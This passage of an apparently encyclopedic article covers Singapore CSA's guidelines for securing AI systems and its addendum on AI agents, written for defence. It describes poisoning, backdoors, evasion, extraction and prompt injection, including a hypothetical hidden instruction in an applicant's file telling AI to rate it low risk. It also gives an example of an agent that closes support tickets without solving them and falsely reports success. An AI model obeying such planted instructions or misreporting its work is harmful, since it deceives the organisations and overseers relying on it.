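# The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore and its guidelines on securing AI systems

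## The agency, the risks to AI systems and the 2024 consultation

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) is the government body in charge of the country's cybersecurity. In October 2024 it published its *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems*, a short document that gives organisations 14 principles for protecting the AI they use against attack. A longer Companion Guide, published with it, lists controls, the practical measures that put the principles into effect. Both documents are voluntary. In June 2026 CSA added a supplement on AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps towards a goal.

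Singapore's government established CSA in 2015. The agency is part of the Prime Minister's Office, but the Ministry of Digital Development and Information manages it. In its *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), CSA says it oversees national cybersecurity functions. It works with the lead body for each sector to protect critical information infrastructure, the computer systems behind essential services. The owners of these systems have legal cybersecurity duties. CSA also raises public awareness of cybersecurity and helps train a cybersecurity workforce. It wrote the Guidelines for "system owners", which covers any organisation that runs an AI system or is considering adopting one, not just those responsible for critical infrastructure.

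### AI as a tool, a target and a threat

CSA sorts the overlap between AI and security under three labels: AI as a tool, AI as a target and AI as a threat. Loh Chee Keong (2025), CSA's lead consultant for AI security, used these labels in *Securing AI Systems*, a briefing for Singapore's Association of Information Security Professionals (AiSP).

AI is a tool when defenders use it. *Journey To Trustworthy And Secure AI*, a CSA article from August 2024, gives the example of the Singapore Police Force and the government's technology agency, which use AI to make a first assessment of whether a website is a scam, so each officer has less to check. AI is a threat when attackers use it, for instance to write convincing phishing emails or produce deepfakes. It is a target when someone attacks the AI system itself. The Guidelines address these attacks, and CSA expressly excludes AI-enabled malware,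 disinformation and deepfake scams from their scope.

CSA also excludes "cybersecurity risks introduced by AI systems" from the scope of the guidelines. This is puzzling, because CSA warns in the introduction that adopting AI can introduce risks to an organisation's other systems, and in the chapter on threats it describes AI as a new way into whatever it connects to. The rest of the text leans towards including these risks. CSA asks owners to consider the security of the whole system, and it concedes that some of its recommended actions overlap with topics it has ruled out.

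CSA also distinguishes AI security from AI safety. Loh defines AI security as ensuring the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an AI system, which means preventing unauthorised access and tampering and keeping the system working when people need it. AI safety is about developing and deploying AI so that it does little harm, whether or not anyone attacks it. Loh treated hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and offensive content as outside the main focus of the briefing. Safety, fairness, transparency and inclusion are also outside the scope of the Guidelines.

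Safety and security problems are harder to tell apart in a running system than in theory. A chatbot that gives a customer dangerous advice has a safety problem if it got the answer wrong, and a security problem if an attacker corrupted its training data. The customer sees the same answer in both cases, and so does the company at first. In its advice on monitoring, CSA therefore asks owners to watch a system's outputs for trouble "whether caused by adversarial attacks or otherwise".

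### Classical risks and adversarial machine learning

AI systems are software and share its ordinary weaknesses, which the Guidelines call classical cybersecurity risks. The first of these is the supply-chain attack. Most organisations build their AI systems with training data, ready-made models and code libraries from outside, and an attacker who tampers with any of these can compromise the system. CSA's example is a model with malware encoded in its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Loh argued that AI makes supply-chain risk worse because so many components come from open-source platforms.

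The next classical risk is intrusion, in which someone gains unauthorised access through a flaw in the model or in the computers it runs on. Poor data handling makes intrusion easier. In *Opening Address by SMS Janil Puthucheary at the AiSP AI Security Summit*, Janil Puthucheary (2024), then a senior minister of state (SMS), recalled how AI researchers at Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of data while trying to share a dataset. The files included passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 Microsoft Teams messages. CSA's remaining classical risk is disruption, for example through a denial-of-service attack, which floods a service with traffic until it stops responding. If the cloud service behind an AI tool goes down, every system that depends on the tool may go down too.

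Adversarial machine learning is the newer group of risks, in which an attacker targets the model or its data to distort the model's behaviour or extract information from it. CSA names four kinds of attack.

- **Poisoning** happens before or during training. The attacker plants malicious or corrupted data in the training set. Someone who can slip mislabelled messages into the data for a spam filter, say, can teach the filter to let their own spam through. In a related attack, the backdoor, the altered model misbehaves only when it meets a particular trigger, so ordinary testing may well miss it.
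- **Evasion** leaves training alone and tricks the finished model with a crafted input. Puthucheary cited researchers at MIT who made a 3D-printed turtle that an image-recognition system took for a rifle, even from different angles. Researchers at McAfee used small changes to speed-limit signs to fool a driving system by Mobileye that Tesla had formerly used.
- **Inference** reveals something about the training data. In the version that CSA defines, membership inference, the attacker works out whether a given record was in the training set. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, learning that a neighbour's record was in the set amounts to learning the diagnosis.
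- **Extraction** copies the model. The attacker sends it many inputs, records the outputs and uses the pairs to build a surrogate that behaves in much the same way. A company that sells access to a model could lose its product like this without anyone breaking into its servers.

These categories overlap. In the speech, Puthucheary mentioned that attackers can manipulate ChatGPT into reproducing its training data, which may include names, addresses and phone numbers. He classed this under classic threats to data privacy, but by the wording of the Guidelines it is adversarial machine learning, since the attacker obtains restricted data by probing the model. It is not extraction as CSA's glossary defines the term, because that definition covers only theft of the model.

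A more important gap concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker changes what a model does by hiding instructions in the text or files it reads. It is not among the four attacks in the main text, where CSA says only that large language models can be vulnerable to "input manipulation attacks", and it is not in the glossary. It does appear in the annex, in a matrix of attack techniques that CSA took from MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base on attacks against AI. Prompt injection is listed under four of the matrix's 14 attack stages: getting in, staying in, gaining further privileges and avoiding detection. A reader who stopped before the annex would therefore have learned mostly about attacks that apply to image classifiers and other predictive models. By January 2025, Loh was giving prompt injection much more space, in a worked example about securing a chatbot.

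Loh also explained why familiar security practices do not fully apply to AI systems. A model's performance can degrade as the data around it changes. Its behaviour can also be probabilistic, which makes outcomes hard to predict or reproduce. An investigator who cannot reproduce a fault will struggle to tell whether an attack caused it. Loh concluded that "we cannot fully eliminate the risks but we can manage them".

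### The international sources

CSA had earlier international guidance to build on. In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published guidelines for secure AI system development, and CSA co-sealed them, meaning it endorsed them under its own name. NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* lists CSA as a signatory, and CSA's page for the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023) gives the total as 23 agencies from 18 countries. CSA also contributed to and co-sealed further international guidance in January 2024.

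The UK-led guidelines of 2023 have four parts: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. CSA kept that sequence almost intact and added a fifth stage for the end of a system's life. The 2023 guidelines are mainly for providers of AI systems, while CSA wrote for organisations that adopt them. Many organisations are both. For example, a firm that builds a customer chatbot on someone else's hosted model is a provider by NCSC's description and a system owner by CSA's.

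When CSA launched the Guidelines, it named three other sources, including MITRE ATLAS and the "Risk Management Framework" of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST has a general framework of that name and a separate one for AI, and CSA did not specify which it meant. ATLAS compiles attackers' tactics and techniques from real incidents, demonstrations by security teams and academic research. It follows the structure of ATT&CK, an older MITRE catalogue that defenders of ordinary networks already use, so they can fit AI attacks into a familiar scheme.

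The last was the Machine Learning Security Top 10 from OWASP, a community project on software security that publishes ranked lists of common risks. The Guidelines also refer readers to OWASP's separate list for applications built on large language models and to NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. CSA adapted its diagram of threats from the OWASP AI Exchange.

Loh's survey of other countries' efforts suggests what CSA found missing. The NCSC principles were high-level. Guidance from the US National Security Agency was specific about deployment but less so about development. A Chinese draft was prescriptive, with thresholds and data categories for filtering "harmful" content, but it applied to domestic providers of generative AI. CSA settled on a set of principles that it calls "evergreen" and a Companion Guide that it said it can update more often as the technology changes. The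 UK government's later *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* in turn lists both documents among its references.

### The consultation of 2024

Puthucheary announced the consultation on 3 July 2024, at AiSP's first AI Security Summit. The document was then titled "Technical Guidelines for Securing AI Systems", and he promised "practical measures" for system owners. When the drafts appeared on 31 July, the title no longer included "Technical". The change fits the split into two documents, since most of the practical measures went into the Companion Guide. In its notice, *Public Consultation on Securing AI Systems* (2024), CSA invited comments from international partners, industry, academia and the public until 15 September.

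CSA received 28 submissions, which it said came from AI and technology companies, cybersecurity firms and professional associations. It did not mention universities or civil-society groups. CSA launched the final documents on 15 October at Singapore International Cyber Week, an annual conference, 30 days after the consultation closed.

The respondents' requests are mostly unknown. CSA's launch announcement does not name the respondents or describe their requests, and says only that the comments helped CSA to give clearer advice and bring the text closer to international standards. BSA, a trade group for the software industry, made its participation public, but its notice *Singapore* (2024), dated 20 September, records only that the group welcomed the chance to comment.

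Law firms summarised the drafts for their clients in August 2024, which allows a rough check on what changed. The most detailed summary, Rajah & Tann's *Public Consultation on Proposed Guidelines to Secure AI Systems* (2024), lists 14 headings under five stages, a four-step risk assessment, and the same classical and adversarial risks described above. The headings and steps all match the final text nearly word for word. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024) reported that the draft already excluded safety, fairness, transparency and the misuse of AI in cyberattacks. The firm also reported that the draft Companion Guide already had checklists for each stage and worked examples.

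Law firms' notes point to two possible small changes between the draft and the final text, though the evidence for both is weak. Rajah & Tann wrote that attacks could lead to "harmful and unfair model outcomes", while the final text refers to "harmful or otherwise undesired" ones. CSA may have dropped "unfair" because fairness was out of scope, or the word may have been the law firm's own. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *CSA seeks comments on draft guidelines and companion guide* (2024) does not mention testing models by attacking them, but the firm's October note, *CSA launches guidelines and companion guide on securing AI systems* (2024), mentions "AI benchmarking and red-teaming" at the deployment stage. That phrase matches CSA's launch announcement. The Guidelines themselves call more generally for "appropriate and effective security checks and evaluation" before release.

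The consultation therefore left the framework of the Guidelines unchanged. Any substantial changes must be in the explanatory text under the headings or in the Companion Guide, and the firms' summaries are too brief to show them. None of the firms counted the controls in the draft, so it is unclear from their summaries whether the final total of 51 was an increase or a reduction. CSA continued to accept suggestions after the launch and, in *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems* (2024), promised to maintain both documents as "living resources". A year later it consulted the public again, on a draft addendum about AI agents that the minister Josephine Teo announced at the next Cyber Week (TechNode Global, 2025).

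## The October 2024 guidelines: five lifecycle stages and 51 controls

CSA organised the Guidelines around a lifecycle approach, which means managing security at each of five stages: planning and design, development, deployment, operations and maintenance, and end of life. Each of the 14 principles belongs to one stage, and the Companion Guide breaks the principles down into 51 controls.

### Why hardening the model is not enough

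Hardening a model means making it more resistant to attack, for instance by training it on the kinds of misleading input an attacker might send. At the launch, CSA said hardening alone was not enough. Many of the threats CSA describes bypass the model's defences. An attacker can copy training data from a badly protected server, plant malware in a code library or flood the cloud service that runs the model.

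CSA asks everyone involved over an AI system's life, not only those who build the model, to learn how attacks could affect the system's purpose and what trade-offs they will have to make. It also expects owners to repeat planning, development and deployment many times as they refine a system.

Some organisations already have a machine learning operations (MLOps) pipeline, a routine for building, releasing and running models. These pipelines often have only three stages: design, development and operation. CSA accepts that these will not match its own stages exactly, but says MLOps teams will still find the advice relevant from planning to operations. That range excludes end of life, so an organisation with such a pipeline may have to assign disposal to someone outside the MLOps team.

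CSA also advises owners to consider assessing risks more often than they would for conventional software. It reasons that ordinary software follows rules that programmers wrote, while an AI system learns from data and makes decisions without detailed instructions for each task. This is a little loose, because many models stop learning once they are in use, but their risks can still change. Loh's point that a model's performance degrades as data changes also applies to fixed models, and a supplier may update a hosted model without the customer doing anything.

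CSA does not specify how often owners should carry out the assessments, but it suggests supplementing them with continuous monitoring and feedback. The UK government is more specific in the implementation guide for its AI security code, where "regularly" can mean anything from continuously or daily for high-risk uses to quarterly or yearly for low-risk ones.

### The four-step risk assessment

CSA tells owners to start with a risk assessment, because AI has too many uses for one set of measures to suit them all. The process has four steps:

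1. Assess the security risks to the AI system, using best practice or the organisation's existing risk framework. CSA points to two of its earlier guides, one on threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how) and one on assessing risks to critical information infrastructure.
2. Decide which risks to address first, based on their level, their impact and the resources available.
3. Choose controls, for example from the Companion Guide, and apply them across the lifecycle.
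4. Evaluate the risk that remains, and either accept it or treat it further.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that catalogues national AI policies, says this process underpins the whole framework. The process lets an owner give some of the 14 principles more weight than others. A company with a small budget may knowingly leave some risks for later and accept others permanently.

Loh said that an organisation's existing risk framework can cover steps 1, 2 and 4. Only the choice of controls is then new, which should reduce the work for a company that already manages its risks well. But a general risk framework covers only the risks that staff put into it, so a team that has never heard of membership inference will not think to assess it.

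### The 14 principles

This may be why CSA put training first. Under planning and design, it asks organisations to teach everyone from developers to senior leaders about the security risks of AI, so that they can make informed decisions about adopting it. The other principle at this stage, to conduct a security risk assessment, largely repeats step 1, though CSA adds that the owner should model threats to the whole system. Both principles are meant to prevent a company from committing to a system before anyone has asked how it could go wrong, rather than to stop a particular attack.

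Development has four principles. One is to secure the supply chain, for which CSA asks owners to assess and monitor their training data, models, software libraries and APIs (interfaces that let programs use each other's services). Suppliers should follow security policies and international standards, or the owner should manage the risk another way. CSA suggests checking code, consulting databases of known vulnerabilities and using a software bill of materials, which lists every component in a product. These checks help protect against tampered libraries and against models that carry malware.

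Whether a ready-made model is trustworthy in other respects is harder to judge. Wong Onn Chee, who co-leads OWASP's Singapore chapter, spoke at the same meeting as Loh and asked how anyone can evaluate the models on Hugging Face, a public repository. Wong added that users of closed models are "at the mercy of the LLM service vendor".

CSA next asks owners to consider security when they choose a model, looking at factors such as how complex the model is, how easily people can explain its outputs and how sensitive its training data is. This choice can remove some risks entirely. For example, a company that only sorts invoices into categories may not need a large language model, and without one it need not worry about prompt injection.

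The remaining development principles concern theft and tampering. Owners should track their AI-related assets, including prompts, logs and assessments as well as models and data, and control who can change them. Keeping a record of versions lets an owner restore a clean copy if someone corrupts the current one. The development environment needs access controls, logging, secure default settings and separation from other environments. Without these, an intruder could read personal data in the training set, poison that data or copy the model.

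At deployment, CSA asks for much the same protection for the computers that run the finished system, plus firewalls. It also asks for an incident plan that covers response, escalation and repair. Its examples of incidents range from a malfunctioning chatbot to disruption of critical infrastructure. The last deployment principle is to release a system only after suitable security checks, to reduce the risk of misuse, data breaches and manipulation.

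The operations and maintenance stage has four principles, the first of which is to monitor inputs. Monitoring is the main defence against evasion and other crafted inputs, and logging the inputs helps investigators work out later what happened. CSA is unusually tentative here and says owners "may wish to" monitor and log inputs. It notes that outside providers may not keep such logs, for privacy reasons. Owners who keep them face the same privacy problem, since people type confidential information into chatbots, so the logs also need protection.

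Owners should also monitor outputs and behaviour for signs of intrusion, compromise or data drift, in which the data a model receives in use diverges from its training data. When they update a model or its data, they should consider how the model's behaviour could change. They should also give users a way to report problems, because monitoring will miss some attacks.

The end-of-life stage has one principle, secure disposal of data and models. Deleting only the training data leaves the model open to inference attacks. Someone who finds an old copy can probe it indefinitely, with nobody monitoring the inputs.

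CSA discusses model theft mainly under the development environment, where a thief would copy the files. An extraction attack, however, steals a model through queries alone. Input monitoring could reveal an unusual volume or pattern of queries, but CSA does not mention this use under its input monitoring principle.

### The Companion Guide and its 51 controls

The Companion Guide has between three and four controls per principle on average. Loh said the controls were meant for decision makers, developers and cybersecurity teams to tailor to the threats they face. The numbering follows the Guidelines, so control 2.1.2 is the second control under principle 2.1, which covers the supply chain. For each control, the owner marks "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and describes what was done.

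The Companion Guide also has technical annexes. According to the consultancy Tsaaro's *AI Security Simplified*, they explain three kinds of testing. In white-box testing the tester can see all of the code and internal logic, in grey-box testing only part of it, and in black-box testing only the inputs and outputs. The annexes also describe ways to harden a model:

- Adversarial training adds examples of attacks to the training data, so that the model learns to handle them.
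- An ensemble combines several models, so that an input has to fool more than one of them.
- Defensive distillation trains a "student" model on the graded confidence scores of a "teacher" model, instead of on plain right answers. The aim is to make the student harder to fool.
- Explainability techniques show why a model made a prediction, which can help to reveal a weakness.

Loh showed how five of the controls apply to a chatbot that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When someone asks a question, the chatbot searches a collection of documents and gives the most relevant passages, along with the question, to a language model, which writes an answer.

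| Control | What the chatbot's owner did |
|---|---|
| 2.1.2: ensure that data, models and libraries come from trusted sources | Took the data from official websites and subscribed to a trusted cloud provider |
| 2.2.3: consider model hardening | Wrote a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, to limit how the model responds |
| 3.3.2: benchmark and test models before use | Tried standard questions, problematic inputs and complex questions on the chatbot's subject |
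| 4.1.1: monitor inputs for attacks and suspicious activity | Installed a gateway to detect and filter prompt injection |
| 4.2.2: ensure human oversight of outputs where viable | Had the system manager regularly review the logs for anomalous responses |

The owner recorded the sources and tests in a model card, a short document that describes a model. The card also mentioned a limit on request rates to reduce the risk of denial of service.

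Most of these measures deal with prompt injection. The system prompt contains instructions on what the model should refuse, the gateway is meant to catch attacks on those instructions, and the manager looks for any that got through. Using several safeguards so that one failure does not expose the whole system is called defence in depth.

The system prompt is the weakest layer. "Model hardening" is a loose description of it, since a system prompt leaves the model unchanged, whereas adversarial training produces a different model. In a talk at the same meeting that covered OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language-model applications, Wong warned against using a system prompt as a security control and recommended guardrails that work independently of the model. The gateway in Loh's example could be one.

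A gateway that checks only what users type would miss instructions hidden in a retrieved document. The main protection against those is control 2.1.2, which depends on the official websites staying free of tampering. The manager reviews the logs after the chatbot has answered, which can uncover an attack and help prevent the next one, but is too late to stop the answer from reaching the user.

Loh's chatbot is also an easy case because its documents come from official websites. Many companies want a chatbot that can search their internal files. Wong described an intern who asks for a sample financial report based on the latest one approved by the chief financial officer. The request doesn't look like an attack, so a prompt injection filter would probably let it through. The system has to check which files the intern may see, and none of the five controls in the chatbot example deals with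 that.

### Voluntary status and the UK's approach

Both documents are voluntary, and CSA describes the Companion Guide as not "mandatory, prescriptive, or exhaustive". Since fairness is outside the scope of the Guidelines, a bank could follow all 14 principles and still run a model that treats loan applicants unfairly. According to Tsaaro, however, the Companion Guide's list of testing tools includes some that assess fairness and transparency.

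The principles in the Guidelines have no legal force, and some are so broad that almost any organisation could claim to follow them. On updates, for example, CSA asks only that owners have considered the risks and "appropriately managed" them. In a client alert, the lawyers Kong and Goh said that following the Guidelines properly would take substantial investment in secure infrastructure, continuous monitoring and incident response. A company under pressure to cut costs can skip that work, since the Guidelines do not oblige it to do any.

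CSA replies that AI has too many uses for one prescription. This is a good argument against a fixed list of controls. A gateway that filters prompt injection is useful for a chatbot but pointless for a model that scores card payments, and the checklist allows for such differences with its "not applicable" option. The argument is weaker against binding rules of any kind, because a government could require all owners to assess risks, plan for incidents and dispose of models securely, and still let them choose their controls.

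The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore, which represents nearly 650 companies, told CSA that it valued the confirmation that the later Addendum, like the guidelines, was not mandatory (AmChamSG, 2026).

Loh described the Guidelines as a way to raise the baseline, and said that CSA would adapt the controls to each sector's requirements for higher-risk uses. On the day of the launch, CSA and Resaro, an AI testing company, also published a *Discussion Paper on Securing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), which called for technical tools, research and training programmes alongside governance frameworks.

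Like CSA's guidelines, the UK's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice is voluntary, and its 13 principles are mapped to phases of the AI lifecycle. It has a clearer route to a formal standard, because the UK government planned to use it as the basis for a global standard at ETSI, a European standards body. The government also expects organisations to follow the code's recommendations unless they do not apply to the type of model in use, which is firmer than CSA's request that owners "consider" its principles.

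John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the technology company Kainos, wrote the implementation guide for the British code. Like the Companion Guide, it uses worked examples. Its four scenarios are a chatbot built on an outside provider's model, a fraud detector, a company that sells access to its own language model, and a small organisation that develops an open-access one. The last two concern model developers, who are less central to CSA's advice.

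Like the Guidelines, the British guide excludes misuse of AI, but it covers some related problems, such as bias and copyright, where poor security can make them worse. It does not explain how to verify that an organisation has met the code. The government left that to standards bodies and the certification industry, so for now a British company's claim to follow the code is about as hard to check as a Singaporean company's claim to follow the Guidelines.

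### Revisions since 2024

CSA promised updates, but its website shows no sign of a new edition of the Companion Guide. The page for the two documents is still dated 15 October 2024. In June 2026, CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) described both as documents from October 2024.

The Companion Guide draws on OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications, which has since changed. The 2025 edition that Wong presented adds two entries, one on leaked system prompts and one on weaknesses in how RAG systems store and search their documents. The second matters for anyone building a chatbot like the one in Loh's example. For AI agents, CSA left the 2024 text unchanged and put its new advice in the Addendum.

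## The 2025–2026 addendum on AI agents

An attacker's hidden instruction usually makes an ordinary chatbot give a bad answer, but it might make an agent with access to a company's email and payment systems forward a contract or pay a false invoice. When CSA (2025) released the draft Addendum on 22 October 2025, it said that agents' new capabilities and their access to tools and data increased the potential impact of an attack or failure.

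The Addendum concentrates on rogue actions, in which an agent does something its owner did not want, such as deleting a database, and on the disclosure of sensitive data. Both dangers grow with an agent's access and autonomy. An agent that reads only public websites has little to leak, and one that has to ask before every step gives people a chance to catch its mistakes.

In a separate discussion paper with FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, CSA described conventional controls as necessary but not sufficient for agents. For example, access control checks whether an account may open a file, but an agent that has read an attacker's instructions is still using a legitimate account.

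### Autonomy and capabilities

The Addendum adapts the Guidelines' risk assessment to agents. The owner rates the system's autonomy, lists its capabilities, maps its workflow and traces untrusted data through it before choosing controls. CSA uses an autonomy scale from the chip company NVIDIA.

| Level | How the system chooses its steps | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One request leads to one call to a model | A tool summarises an email |
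| 1 | The system makes several calls in a fixed order | A tool translates an email, then summarises it |
| 2 | The model chooses between set options at fixed points | A helpdesk system either searches a manual or opens a ticket |
| 3 | The model decides which tools to use, in what order, and when to stop | A coding agent edits and tests a program until it works |

The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most for security, because the owner can no longer check everything the system might do. A level 2 system with three decision points and two options at each has at most eight paths, so a security team can check them all before release. A level 3 agent can repeat steps and revise its plan. Even with a cap of ten steps, an agent with five tools could call them in nearly 10 million different sequences, too many for anyone to review. The owner therefore has to rely more on limiting what the agent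 can do and monitoring it while it runs.

An agent's risk depends on its capabilities as well as its autonomy. A level 1 system that sends payments can do more damage than a level 3 agent that can only reorganise its own notes. CSA therefore also considers what an agent can do, using a framework from Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech). The framework groups capabilities into cognitive (such as planning), interaction (such as sending emails or browsing the web) and operational (such as running code or managing files). The security company CrowdStrike welcomed this "capability-centric" approach in its *Request for Comment Response* (2025).

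### Taint tracing

Once the capabilities are listed, the owner draws the workflow, showing where data enters, which models and tools handle it, and what the system can do as a result. The owner then uses taint tracing to follow untrusted data through the diagram. Anything from outside the owner's control, such as a customer's message or a web page, counts as tainted, and so does everything it touches. The owner looks for places where tainted data can reach a sensitive action.

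The technique comes from ordinary software security, where a program can often track data from one variable to the next. Language models make this harder because they process all their input together. If an agent reads nine trusted documents and one tainted web page, no one can easily tell which parts of its answer the web page influenced. The cautious course is to treat the whole answer as tainted.

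Applied strictly, that rule would soon mark nearly everything a busy agent produces as tainted. The owner therefore needs checks that can make data trusted again, such as comparing it with an official record or having a staff member review it. Having another model rewrite the text isn't enough, since the second model can follow the same hidden instruction.

In its *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation Feedback* (2025), the American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore (AmChamSG) asked how companies could identify tainted flows without building "entirely new, resource-intensive systems". It also asked how to define trust, since a definition that suits a bank may not suit a small retailer, and how much weight to give taint tracing relative to other controls.

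Taint tracing can take little work for a level 2 system, because a small team can do it on a diagram and needs to repeat it only when the workflow changes. At level 3, a diagram can show which tools and data the agent can reach, but not the order in which it will use them. Tracing the actual flows means labelling data while the agent runs, which is the kind of engineering the chamber hoped to avoid. A company without the resources for this could assume that all the agent's output is tainted and put a check before every sensitive action.

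AmChamSG suggested using existing data classification schemes to mark trust boundaries. These schemes usually record how confidential a file is, so they would help prevent improper disclosure. They are less useful for finding tainted data, because an attack may be in a public web page or in a highly confidential file that a customer uploaded.

### The 21 controls

The Addendum has 21 numbered controls, which supplement the 51 in the Companion Guide. CSA arranged the new controls by lifecycle stage, from planning and design to operations and maintenance, but included no end-of-life stage. The disposal principle in the Guidelines still applies, since CSA intended the documents to be read together, but it concerns data and models. A retired agent may also leave behind passwords, access rights and scheduled tasks in other systems, and an intruder could use any access the owner forgets to remove.

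Several of the controls limit what an agent can do. An agent that answers questions about orders needs to read the order database but not change it. If the owner gives it read-only access, a successful prompt injection cannot make it alter an order. This protection is more reliable than a filter because it does not depend on recognising the attack. However, such limits also make agents less useful, because people buy agents to do things for them.

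Authorisation determines what an agent may do on a particular person's behalf. Without it, an agent with its own broad access to company files could fetch documents for a user, such as Wong's intern, who isn't allowed to open them. A safer agent works with the intern's permissions and loses them when the task ends.

Agents that work together need controls on their communication. They may use shared protocols such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents exchange tasks. Authentication can prove that a message came from the company's own research agent, but the message can still carry tainted data if that agent has read a malicious web page.

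Human approval is a last check before an action takes effect, but it works badly if people have to approve too much. Someone who receives 200 requests a day and spends two minutes on each has nearly seven hours of work, and will probably start clicking "approve" without reading. The Addendum's list of threats to agents, taken from OWASP, includes "Overwhelming Human in the Loop", in which an attacker exploits this kind of overload.

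CSA gave similar advice in a separate advisory on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. According to Digital Watch's *Singapore warns of cybersecurity risks from autonomous AI agents*, CSA told organisations to give agents a narrow scope and their own credentials, changed regularly, to keep persistent logs, and to require human approval for irreversible actions. It also recommended proxies that enforce policy. A proxy sits between the agent and its tools and can block a forbidden request even when the agent treats it as legitimate.

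Owners have less control over agents they buy as software as a service, which the supplier runs and customers use online. CSA admits that its advice has limits here. A customer often cannot see the full workflow, trace data through it or insert a proxy. Customers can mostly just choose a supplier, agree contract terms, adjust the settings the supplier offers and decide which company data to connect.

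### An example: client onboarding

CSA illustrates the method with three case studies: coding assistants, automated client onboarding and automated fraud detection. Onboarding is a good test because a company has to accept documents from people it does not yet know. In a simplified system at a bank, an applicant uploads identity papers and a company profile. One agent extracts the details, a second searches the web for signs of fraud, and a third rates the risk and recommends whether to open an account.

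Untrusted data enters through the applicant's files and the web search. Suppose the company profile contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI system to rate the applicant as low risk. The first agent reads it and copies it into its notes. The notes are then tainted, as are the risk rating and the recommendation that depend on them.

| Point in the workflow | What could go wrong | Control that would help |
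|---|---|---|
| The first agent reads the files | It passes on a hidden instruction | Accept only set fields, such as name and registration number, and check them against an official register |
| The second agent searches the web | A web page tells it to send out the applicant's data | Give it search access only, with no way to send messages or open client files |
| The third agent rates the risk | Tainted notes from another agent lower the rating | Treat messages from the other agents as untrusted, and apply fixed rules for high-risk cases |
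| The bank opens the account | The bank accepts a fraudulent client | Require approval from a member of staff |

The first control removes most of the danger from the applicant's files, because a registration number is too short to contain an instruction. It cannot do the same for the web search, where useful information, such as a news article about fraud, is in ordinary prose with no fixed format. The agent has to read the article to judge whether it matters.

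The bank would therefore depend heavily on the final approval and on what the reviewer sees. If the screen shows only the third agent's summary, the reviewer reads tainted text and may approve the account for the reasons the attacker supplied. The reviewer also needs to see the original documents and the result of the register check. Even with these, the second agent could have disclosed information minutes before the approval, and only the limits on its access address that risk.

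### From draft to final text

The consultation ran for about ten weeks, until 31 December 2025, compared with less than seven weeks for the original documents. CSA published the final Addendum on 17 June 2026, five and a half months after the consultation closed, and this wait was much longer than for the Guidelines.

The final version kept the draft's purpose and broad structure. When CSA announced it, the agency described the same two parts, one on assessing risks and one on controls, and the same three kinds of case study. CSA thanked partners in industry, government and other countries but did not say which suggestions it had accepted.

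The method meets some of AmChamSG's requests better than others. Rating autonomy and mapping the workflow help a company decide where taint tracing is worthwhile. They do less to define "adequate" human oversight, which the chamber wanted CSA to explain, particularly for irreversible decisions and for agents that act faster than people can follow. The OpenClaw advisory indicates which actions need approval, but a company also has to know how many requests one person can handle and what evidence that person should see. A company could test its oversight by deliberately inserting bad requests and counting how many the reviewers catch.

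The chamber also proposed regular penetration tests, especially after changes to an application. In these tests, security staff attack the system to find its weaknesses. Testing after changes suits agents well because a tool added after the owner mapped the workflow can open a new route to a sensitive action.

AmChamSG's request for a reference to ISO 42001 concerned governance more than technical questions of defence, such as whether a web page can influence a payment. ISO 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and companies can obtain certification against it. AmChamSG acknowledged that the Companion Guide already addressed governance, but wanted a benchmark that firms in different countries would recognise. A reference to the standard would help multinational companies avoid duplicate paperwork.

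### AI safety in a security document

The Guidelines exclude AI safety, but the Addendum covers some of it. Its threat list includes misaligned and deceptive behaviour, in which an agent pursues a goal in ways its owner did not intend or misleads people about what it is doing. An attacker may cause this behaviour, but it can also occur without one. For example, an agent told to close as many support tickets as possible might close them without solving anyone's problem and then report success.

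Neither taint tracing nor a prompt injection filter would catch this agent. Taint tracing detects danger that arrives with untrusted data, but here the instruction came from the owner and every ticket could be genuine. Limits on agency and human approval still help because they restrict harmful actions whatever the cause. That is a good reason for a security agency to cover the problem, even though doing so blurs the boundary CSA drew in 2024.

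CSA also advises owners to check model cards for alignment problems before choosing a model. This takes little effort and may rule out a model with known faults. But the developer usually writes the card, and the tests it reports cannot cover every combination of tools and instructions that a customer might use, so the owner still has to test the finished agent.

### Personal agents

The Addendum is for organisations that can assign staff to map workflows and review logs. Many people now use agents on their own. On 6 November 2026, CSA, GovTech and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issued the *Joint Advisory by the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore* (2026), which gives guidance on using personal AI agents safely and securely. Computer Weekly reported that IMDA already had a governance framework for agents and was preparing guidelines for testing them.

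CSA noted in an earlier advisory that variants of the personal agent OpenClaw had appeared, including NanoClaw and Nvidia's NemoClaw. Digital Watch reported that CSA told organisations to evaluate whether such variants met their security requirements, because safeguards for agents were still maturing. An employee who connects a personal agent to a work account can skip that evaluation and give the agent access to company data before anyone has rated its autonomy or mapped its workflow.

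## AI Verify, the Digital Trust Centre and the binding cyber rules of 2026

IMDA, which joined CSA in the advisory on personal agents, runs AI Verify, Singapore's main programme for testing AI. AI Verify is two years older than the Guidelines and covers some topics they omit, such as fairness. *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022), an announcement published by CIO World Asia, covered both AI Verify and the new Digital Trust Centre (DTC), a research centre that now serves as the country's AI Safety Institute.

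### AI Verify and the testing kits

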